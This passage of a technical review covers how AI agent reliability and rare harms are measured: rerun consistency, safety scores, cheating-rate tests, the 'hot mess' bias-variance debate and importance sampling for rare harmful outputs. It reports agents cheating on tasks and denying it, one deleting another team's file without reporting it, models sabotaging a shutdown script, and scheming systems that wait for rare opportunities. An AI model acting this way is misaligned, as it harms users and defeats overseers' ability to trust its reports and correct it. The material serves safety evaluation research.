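Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 validation tasks of GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. They left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0, except for reasoning models, whose providers do not let users set it.

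Outcome consistency was modest for every model, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Costs varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA. As GAIA's tasks became harder, consistency usually rose or fell steadily, depending on the model, rather than being lowest at medium difficulty, as the researchers had thought it might be.

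With only five runs per task, these scores probably overstate the models' true consistency somewhat. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time on every task has a true outcome consistency of 0, but the formula gives an average of 0.2 with five runs because the observed success rate varies around half by chance. Readers found a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier version of the study, so numbers quoted from that version may be wrong.

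The models were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Some of this gap follows from the definitions, because runs with the same action frequencies can still differ in order, but runs with different frequencies must also have different sequences. The order score can therefore never be higher than the frequency score. The finding is the size of the gap, which the researchers describe as substantial.

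They combine consistency with how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results and how robust the agent is to faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where the worst violations have a severity of 1. The agent in their example, which causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs, scores 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, that agent would score only 0.0025 lower overall than an otherwise identical agent that never does harm. They describe violations as a "tail phenomenon" and recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard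 constraint. Probability and average severity should also be reported alongside the safety score, because an agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of runs also scores 0.99.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in a proposal for banks. Under the proposal, an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement cannot receive a certificate, however well it performs on average.

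On τ-bench, a language model judged whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers persuade them to break company policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. The most recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. But 26 tasks with five runs each make only 130 runs per model. Even if those runs were independent and contained no violations, the true violation rate could be as high as 2.3% (the 95% confidence bound from the rule of three).

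### Early forks in office work

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 real business programs, including accounting, personnel and customer-management software. The agents worked through a web browser, and most tasks took more than 100 steps. Each task has several checkpoints, so an agent can earn partial credit. The best model earned 43.9% of the available points but completed only 3.8% of tasks.

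The researchers ran four models three times each. Using a model's best score on each task from the three attempts, instead of its score from a single attempt, raised the average by about 8 points. This best-of-three average includes partial scores, unlike the pass@3 defined earlier, which counts only complete successes.

Scores varied much more on some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three runs of an employee grievance task. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time, which made it both the most consistent and the worst of the models with three runs on that task.

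Shi and colleagues attribute the spread to early decisions that differ between runs, such as which program to open first, how to read an unclear form field, or whether to retry a failed step. An agent that uses 50 steps on an approach that doesn't work may have too few left to finish. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to register a company as a customer but also filled in the contact person's name, so the accounting program created an individual customer instead. The agent attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong record. A balance report later showed the person's name with the company's name in brackets, and the agent took this as confirmation. It lost ten of the task's 33 points because of the mistake, although the checkpoint for the customer record was worth only one.

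These cases make the explanation plausible but don't prove it, because the researchers did not restart runs from the suspected forks to see whether a different choice changed the result. They also rule out the environment as a cause because they restored the same starting state before every run. But programs can still respond faster or slower during a run, and the researchers mention delayed processing as a problem for agents.

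### From failure to misconduct

Most of these reruns measure success rather than harm. SWE-Bench-Verified's tests check whether the repaired code works, so an agent that also deleted an unrelated file might still pass. Someone could search the 60,000 trajectories for harmful actions, but an action with a probability of one in a thousand per run has only a 1% chance of appearing in ten runs of a task. If every task carried that risk, at least one harmful run would almost certainly appear among all 5,000 runs of one agent at one temperature, but pooling the runs would not show which tasks are dangerous. One harmful run out of ten is compatible with a harm rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45% on that task.

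The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures misconduct directly and covers newer models. One of its tests gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the same test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

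According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but the article does not give the number of variants. One variant per scenario would make 125 runs per model. No whole number of cheating runs out of 125 gives 4.1%, so at least some scenarios probably had several variants. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. With that many runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be about one cheating run, and its true rate could be close to 4%. The order of the leading models is therefore uncertain, but their lead over Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance.

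The UK's AI Security Institute published a similar test of five earlier models in July 2026, using cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%), according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would be about 11% to 17%, so even 475 runs do not clearly separate the two models' cheating rates.

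Such rates also depend on how well the judge recognises cheating. To avoid this problem, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable for the planted exploits, though agents may also find others.

A 4% average could mean that the agent always cheats in one of 25 scenarios or occasionally cheats in all of them. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps to tell these cases apart. But five runs of a single variant provide little evidence, since an agent that cheats in 4% of runs would complete all five without cheating 82% of the time.

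## Whether disagreement between runs predicts failure or harm

Suppose a run causes harm with probability p, and testers record 1 for a harmful run and 0 for a harmless one. The variance between runs is then p(1 − p), which is zero both for an agent that never deletes real customer records and for one that deletes them every time. The outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measure equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so both agents would get the same score of 1.

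| Harm rate | Variance between runs | Chance that three runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 27% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 27% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.3% |

Spread in a yes-or-no outcome therefore adds no information beyond the harm rate, and it can't distinguish a very low rate from a very high one. Spread in the path can add information, because paths may differ even when outcomes don't. Suppose ten runs of the merging task harm no real customers, but the agent matches customers by email address in six runs and by surname and postcode in four. The observed harm rate is zero, but the four runs with the riskier rule are a warning. Whether general measures of path spread give useful warnings is an empirical question, and most of the evidence concerns wrong answers rather than harm.

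### Agreement and accuracy on 200 questions

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran each of four models as an agent ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, for 8,000 runs in total. Answering each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed in with eight irrelevant ones. The agents could search for a document, retrieve it or submit an answer. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions in each set of ten runs, and called the task consistent if there were two or fewer and inconsistent if there were four or more.

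| Model | Accuracy, consistent tasks | Accuracy, inconsistent tasks | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |

The last column gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well disagreement identifies failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen task where the agent's most common answer was wrong has a higher disagreement score than one where it was right, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Mehta reports the best of several disagreement measures for each model, which probably makes these values a little too high. The number of action sequences was the best measure only for Gemini. For the other three models, the best measure was how evenly the final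 answers were divided, rather than any measure of spread in the path.

The best disagreement rule for Claude caught 64% of the tasks Claude got wrong, but 76% of the tasks it flagged were false alarms. Asking models to rate their own confidence worked worse than measuring disagreement. On 100 questions, three models' self-ratings had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for disagreement.

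In 50.5% of tasks, Llama's runs had taken different actions by the second step, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right 71.7% of the time on tasks where its runs differed this early and 85.8% on the others. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. But agreement at the second step predicted success poorly, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.60, so testers can't save money by stopping all the runs after two steps and comparing them.

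Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding whether to answer than for choosing an answer. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but those agents then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini gained about one point.

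Under this rule, Claude answered 61.8% of the questions and got 87.8% of those right, so it correctly answered 54% of all questions, down from 81.5% with a single run. It would have correctly answered about 71% of the questions it declined. The rule may still be worth using where a wrong answer is much worse than none. It also requires that the three runs change nothing, as in Mehta's test, where the agents only read documents. The database company could try the rule on copies of its database, but not on the live one.

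Mehta repeated part of the study on 50 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per model and task. Variability, measured this time as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean, was 18% for Claude, 30% for GPT-5, 47% for Gemini and 69% for Llama, the same order as on HotpotQA. The order of four models would match by chance about 4% of the time, so this is some evidence that variability is a lasting property of a model. However, Mehta had success rates for only ten of the coding tasks, and the check does not establish that disagreement predicts failure in coding.

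### Hard tasks and failing runs

Agents disagree more on hard questions and fail them more often, so disagreement could just be a sign of difficulty. Mehta tested this by grouping the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. Among the 132 easy questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent questions shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Claude was consistently right on so many questions that there was little variation left to explain. Disagreement therefore contains some information beyond difficulty, but not much for most of these models.

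A sign of difficulty is still useful to a company that wants to know which tasks to keep away from an agent, but it doesn't help decide whether to stop a run already in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a test can fail to separate these two purposes. An agent solved one Django programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A detector could ignore the runs and give every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The detector would rank 81 correctly and one wrongly, and the 18 pairs from the same task would be ties, which count half. Its AUROC would therefore be (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, although within either task it would be no better than guessing.

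In large collections of runs, more than 99.93% of such pairs compare different tasks or different models. A detector based only on task difficulty reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task by the same model, detectors using the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping unpromising runs early saved a worthwhile amount of computation only when AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Mehta's disagreement score also cannot distinguish between runs of the same task, because all ten runs share one score.

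*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that measures of a model's uncertainty separate failures from successes mainly near the end of a run, because agents often abandon one line of search for another. It recommends retrying after an uncertain final step rather than interrupting the agent midway. However, a warning at the end comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as deleting records. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that each step off a task's standard solution path raised by 22.7 percentage points the probability that the next step would also be off it, which may help explain why problems build up.

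### Error as bias and variance

Disagreement between runs also matters in a debate about how advanced AI will fail. An AI that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, whereas an erratic one should make different mistakes each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by splitting a model's error into squared bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The paper's main metric, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model repeats every mistake exactly, to 1, when all the error comes from variance.

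For coding tasks, they record which automated tests the agent's code passes and measure the squared distance from passing them all. If the code passes a single test in a share q of runs, the error for that test is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). The test's error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals q, its pass rate.

Applying the same arithmetic to a harm that occurs at rate p gives an error of p, a variance of p(1 − p) and an error-incoherence of 1 − p. A harm that occurs in one run out of 1,000 therefore scores 99.9%, even if the agent follows the same deliberate plan in every harmful run. This means a high score on a rare harm is not evidence that the harm is an accident.

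Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, SWE-bench coding tasks, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they varied the examples in the prompt, using ten different sets and collecting three answers with each. Part of the variance on these questions therefore comes from changes to the prompt, whereas a full rerun would keep the prompt fixed.

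The most robust finding in Anthropic's "hot mess" paper is that error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. Because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, the paper also splits the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, which would be a property of the questions rather than of the models. The experiment does not rule this out.

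Giving a model a larger reasoning budget lowered error-incoherence slightly in most cases, perhaps because the model had more chances to correct itself. Averaging several answers also lowered it, because the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't average over actions this way, because it can't reset the world between attempts.

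Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions, but the same or higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Larger versions reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

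Hägele and colleagues take all this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the model to pursue. They imagine an AI that runs a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. Training a model towards a badly chosen goal would still be dangerous, and they argue that research on that problem becomes relatively more important.

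*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, objects that coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger in most of the experiments. RobertM also points out that the metric ignores the total amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent while almost always achieving its aim. One of the paper's researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

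RobertM also complains that the paper leaves out scheming AI systems, which hide a harmful goal until they can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, answers that such a system "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it would consistently cause the same unwanted outcome. That is right for an AI that carries out its plan in most of the tested runs. But if the AI waited for an opportunity that arose in one run out of 1,000, the metric would record almost pure variance. Testers would have to recreate the opportunity and run the agent there repeatedly to see the consistency.

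### The metric re-measured

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem in the multiple-choice results. The calculation treats each single-letter answer as a probability of nearly 1 for that letter and nearly 0 for the others. It then averages these probabilities using a geometric mean, which puts almost all the probability on the most common answer when the inputs are this extreme. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and nearly all the error counts as variance, however rarely the model makes a mistake.

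Let g be the share of answers that are right and m the share that match the most common answer. The error is then roughly proportional to 1 − g, the squared bias to m − g and the variance to 1 − m. Graham and colleagues invented four sets of nine answers and scored them with the original code:

| The nine answers | g | m | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 8/9 | 8/9 | 1.000 |
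| One right, eight with the same wrong answer | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0.125 |
| Four right, three with one wrong answer and two with another | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0.997 |
| Three right, three with each of two wrong answers | 3/9 | 3/9 | 0.940 |

In the top row, g and m are both 8/9, so the error and the variance are both 1/9 and their ratio is 1. In the second row, g is 1/9 and m is 8/9, so the error is 8/9, the variance is still 1/9, and the ratio is 1/8. Both models give their usual answer at the same rate, but the one that is usually right gets the maximum score for incoherence. It scores higher than a model that picks all three answers equally often.

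Hägele and colleagues report similar results with other ways of splitting the error, but the squared-error version has a milder form of the same problem. It would give 0.89 for the top row and 0.11 for the second, which again equal the shares of right answers.

Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. A better model can therefore get a worse score. Suppose a weak model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gets 20 questions wrong every time and gets each of the other 80 wrong once, so its error-incoherence is 80/280, or 29%. A stronger model always solves those 20 questions and gets 40 of the others wrong once each. It changes its answer half as often, but its error-incoherence is 40/40, or 100%.

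Graham and colleagues then tested three families of open models with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question differ and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The four other measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families, both on these questions and on the science questions.

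This largely removes the multiple-choice evidence that larger models are less consistent. The finding about longer reasoning is harder to dismiss on the same grounds, because models are less accurate on questions that take longer reasoning, and lower accuracy would tend to reduce the score. Hägele and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the re-measurement, although they revised their blog post after the earlier criticism.

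### Models that contradict themselves

Graham and colleagues also argue that varied answers are not necessarily a sign of incoherence, because a question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the options. In one experiment they cite, models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

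The researchers therefore wrote 175 short questions with clear or high-stakes answers, such as whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet. Each model answered every question 20 times, and a judge grouped the answers into positions, counting two positions as different only if no single agent could sincerely hold both. The researchers then calculated an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they divide evenly between two positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06.

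Narrowly fine-tuned models, which researchers use as stand-ins for misaligned AI, were much less consistent. These are ordinary models given extra training on one kind of bad example. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 always took the same position. Another version, trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, often named Hitler when asked "Who are you?" and just as often when asked "Who am I?"

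Some of this may be general damage to the models. The insecure-code model's score on a test of school mathematics fell by 16 percentage points, but the Hitler model's score did not fall. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored consistency in two models trained on politically slanted economics answers. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also found that the preferences of existing models of this kind became less coherent.

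If a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers 40% of the time, that rate alone would not show whether the model has a stable harmful goal that it sometimes hides or is switching between unrelated characters. Reading and grouping repeated answers helps to tell these cases apart, which matters because a safety measure that works on the second kind of model may fail on the first. However, the answers studied here were single replies rather than agent runs.

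### Harm that every run repeats

Agreement between runs is reassuring only if the agent does not repeat its mistakes. In Mehta's study, models were consistently wrong on between 5.5% and 10% of tasks. These made up 61% of the tasks that Claude, the most accurate model, got wrong, but only 25% of those Llama got wrong. About 30% of the consistent errors on hard questions were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real errors that no agreement rule could have removed.

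Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for self-consistent errors in single answers to trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, disagreement may therefore reveal a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

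A detector based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B's inconsistent errors on the science questions, but 0.46 for its self-consistent errors. Comparing different models was more promising. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations, and its AUROC for self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87 when they added the activations of a second model that read the same answers.

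Checking what the agent did against an independent standard is a more direct test for harm than measuring disagreement between runs. Suppose the database agent treats customers with the same surname and postcode as duplicates, and every run deletes the same 300 people and reports success. The runs would have identical outcomes, paths and closing messages. A program that compares the final database with a list of real customers would find the deletions after one run. A language model judge that made the same mistake about duplicates would miss them however many times the agent was rerun.

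A reliable check easily catches an agent that does harm in most reruns. At a harm rate of 90%, three checked runs include at least one harmful run 99.9% of the time, but they include both harmful and harmless runs only 27% of the time.

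## Importance sampling and splitting for rare harmful outputs

Measuring a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million runs if we simply count the harmful ones. Importance sampling and splitting can reach the same precision with fewer runs. Importance sampling draws runs from an altered model that produces harmful outputs more often, then reweights the results to estimate the original model's harm rate. Splitting uses the original model but copies partial runs that seem likely to end in harm and drops others. So far, researchers have tested both methods on language models mostly with single replies, so a run in this section is usually one answer to one prompt.

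### Rare prompts and rare answers

A harm can be rare because few prompts cause it or because a given prompt causes it in few answers. Rerunning one prompt can measure how often its answers are harmful, but it can't show how many other prompts cause the harm.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, credit Wu and Hilton with formalising the problem for language models. In 2024, Wu and Hilton asked how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice for the next one. In their setting the model always outputs its top choice, so only the input is random. Angell and colleagues instead keep the prompt fixed and let the sampled answer vary, as in a full rerun. The same mathematics applies to both problems, but a probability from one can't be used as a probability for the other.

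### Reweighting answers from another model

Let p(x) be the probability that the target model, whose harm rate the testers want to know, gives answer x. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 if not. The harm rate is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. A second model, the proposal model, gives answer x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

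Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over answers from the proposal model. Testers can therefore estimate the harm rate by sampling n answers from the proposal model, giving each harmful one the weight p(x)/q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by n. They calculate p(x) and q(x) by multiplying, for each model separately, the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test approaches the true harm rate, as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful answer the target model can.

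In a simple example with two possible answers, the target model gives the harmful one with probability 0.001, and the proposal model gives it with probability 0.5. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 47 of 100 samples are harmful, the estimate is 47 × 0.002/100, or 0.00094. Its relative error is √(0.5/(100 × 0.5)), or 10%. Naive sampling would need about 100,000 answers for the same precision.

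The best possible proposal model would give only harmful answers, each in proportion to its probability under the target model, so that q(x) = p(x)h(x)/P, where P is the harm rate. Every sample would then have a weight of exactly P, so a single sample would give P without error. But to build this model, testers would need to know P, the quantity they want to estimate, and the probability after every token that the answer will turn out harmful. Calculating that probability directly means summing over all possible continuations. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, put the number of possible ten-token texts at about 10⁴⁷ even for GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards.

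### Estimates for 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues approximate the ideal proposal with less safe versions of the target model, made by shifting its internal activations. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers, but those answers are less like the ones the target model would give. The weights then vary so much that a few samples can dominate the estimate.

Two adjustments keep the proposal closer to the target. The first is to sample each token from a weighted average of the altered and target models' probabilities. The second is to have the altered model write only the first few tokens and the target model finish the answer. After the switch, each token has the same probability under the proposal and the target, so the importance weight stops changing.

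Mixing alone does not control the weights well. If the original model has a share α in the mixture, the ratio p/q for one token can't exceed 1/α, but the weight of an answer is the product of these ratios. With α = 0.5, the weight could in principle reach 2²⁰, or about a million, after 20 tokens. The product is even harder to control over a long agent run, and switching back to the original model early limits how many tokens contribute to it.

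That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the shift, the share of the original model and the point of the switch. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method. They sample answers from many randomly chosen proposal models, keep the harmful ones and weight each by its probability ratio. They then choose the settings that give this weighted collection the highest total log probability. The resulting proposal is the closest available to the ideal one, as estimated from the sampled answers. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests and applied them to all requests.

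The estimates used 1,000 samples per request and generally agreed with the earlier counts, which used 10,000 ordinary samples for each of the same 313 requests. Testing with too few samples per request can rank models wrongly. In the earlier counts, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000. They compared its estimates with counts from 10,000 samples per request, but those counts are imprecise at such low rates, so agreement is a weak test. The comparison also excluded requests with no harmful answers in those samples, which made up 73% of requests for the model Phi-4, so the method's accuracy on the rarest harms is unknown. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting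 Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, report a larger reduction from extrapolating a trend in common behaviour instead of reweighting.

A smaller experiment used questions that don't ask for anything harmful. It measured how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B flattered the user's opinion or invented facts, with 20 leading questions for each fault. One question asked about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer fault.

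### Changes in wording and mistakes by the judge

Small changes in wording can matter more than sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated harm rates were:

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
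| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Picking the worst of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the effect of rewording, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the effect was large. On 100 of the requests, with 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. Ordinary sampling has not confirmed the very low estimates. At a rate of 0.00001%, testers would need about ten million ordinary answers to expect one harmful one.

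A precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting what will happen when the next user asks the same thing differently. This probably applies to agents too. If the database company measured its agent's harm rate on one version of the merging instructions, a small edit by an employee could make the figure useless.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, because testers have to alter its activations. A developer can do this with its own model, but an outside evaluator usually can't.

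A single mistake by the judge can greatly distort the estimate. In the two-answer example, the harmless answer has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, which is about a thousand times the weight of the harmful one. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer among 100 samples, the estimate rises by 0.02, twenty times the true harm rate. Averaged over many tests, the bias is the same as with counting, but here one mistake can cause most of it. People should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

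### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

Importance sampling can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the database agent can delete real customers in two ways. It may match people by surname and postcode, or it may restore an old backup over the current data. The testers know only about the matching mistake and build a proposal model that makes it often:

| Cause of the deletion | Probability, target model | Probability, proposal model | Weight |
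|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by surname and postcode | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Restoring an old backup | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 90 |

The true harm rate is 0.001. In 1,000 runs of the proposal model, there is a 99% chance that no run restores the backup. In that case, about 500 runs make the matching mistake, and the estimate is about 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate, with an apparent relative error of only 3%. In the remaining 1% of cases, at least one run restores the backup, and a single such run raises the estimate to about 0.09, 90 times the true rate.

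The estimate is unbiased because its average over all possible tests is still 0.001, but a company that runs the test once can get an estimate far from that average. A thousand ordinary runs of the agent would have included at least one deletion 63% of the time.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They warn that changing a proposal to produce an event more often can also concentrate its samples on the few versions of the event that are easiest to find. A common check is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It falls when a few samples have most of the weight. In the example, 500 harmful runs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 500, the highest possible, but this doesn't rule out under-coverage because the calculation includes only runs that the proposal produced.

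Methods that learn from examples of the harm are particularly vulnerable to this. The cross-entropy method, for instance, selects settings using only the harmful answers found in the first round of sampling. Yang and colleagues also point out that finding any examples of a very rare event may be as hard as the original problem. Their method needs no examples and instead retrains a copy of the model towards a smoother stand-in for the event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and is adjusted during training in response to the effective sample size.

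They tested it on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They chose events whose probabilities they could also establish in another way. One group of events depended on whether particular tokens appeared, and had probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million. For this group, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as counting, even with the computation for training included. This gain is much larger than Angell and colleagues' mainly because the events were much rarer, which makes counting impractical.

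The estimates were still rough. For events rarer than one in ten million, Yang and colleagues took 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 after training. On average across the events, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. They report this range because the average error in a limited number of tests can miss the rare, enormous errors that matter most. Such an estimate can distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but it would be little help in deciding whether an update had halved an agent's harm rate.

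Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) show in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that an estimate can be much too low if the definition of harm widens after the sampling. They estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, continued a story about a rhinoceros in a toxic way. At the original toxicity threshold, a large count gave a rate of about 4.4 in 100,000, and the method of Angell and colleagues came within 3% of it. When they lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, the counted rate rose to 28.9 in 100,000, but the estimate rose only to 12.1, which was 58% too low.

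Testers who know about the new definition can build a new proposal and sample again. A kind of harm that nobody has thought of is harder to handle, because no one would know to build a new proposal for it.

### Copying partial answers

Splitting avoids this dependence on a proposal because every token comes from the target model. Liu and colleagues adapted a form of it called Weighted Ensemble, which researchers in 1996 devised to simulate how proteins bind to each other. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, the procedure has three steps:

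1. The model extends every partial answer to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. The software sorts the partial answers into groups that seem similarly likely to end in harm.
3. The software gives each group about the same number of places. It fills them by drawing from the group's members at random, in proportion to their weights, and divides the group's total weight equally among the copies.

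At the end, the estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers.
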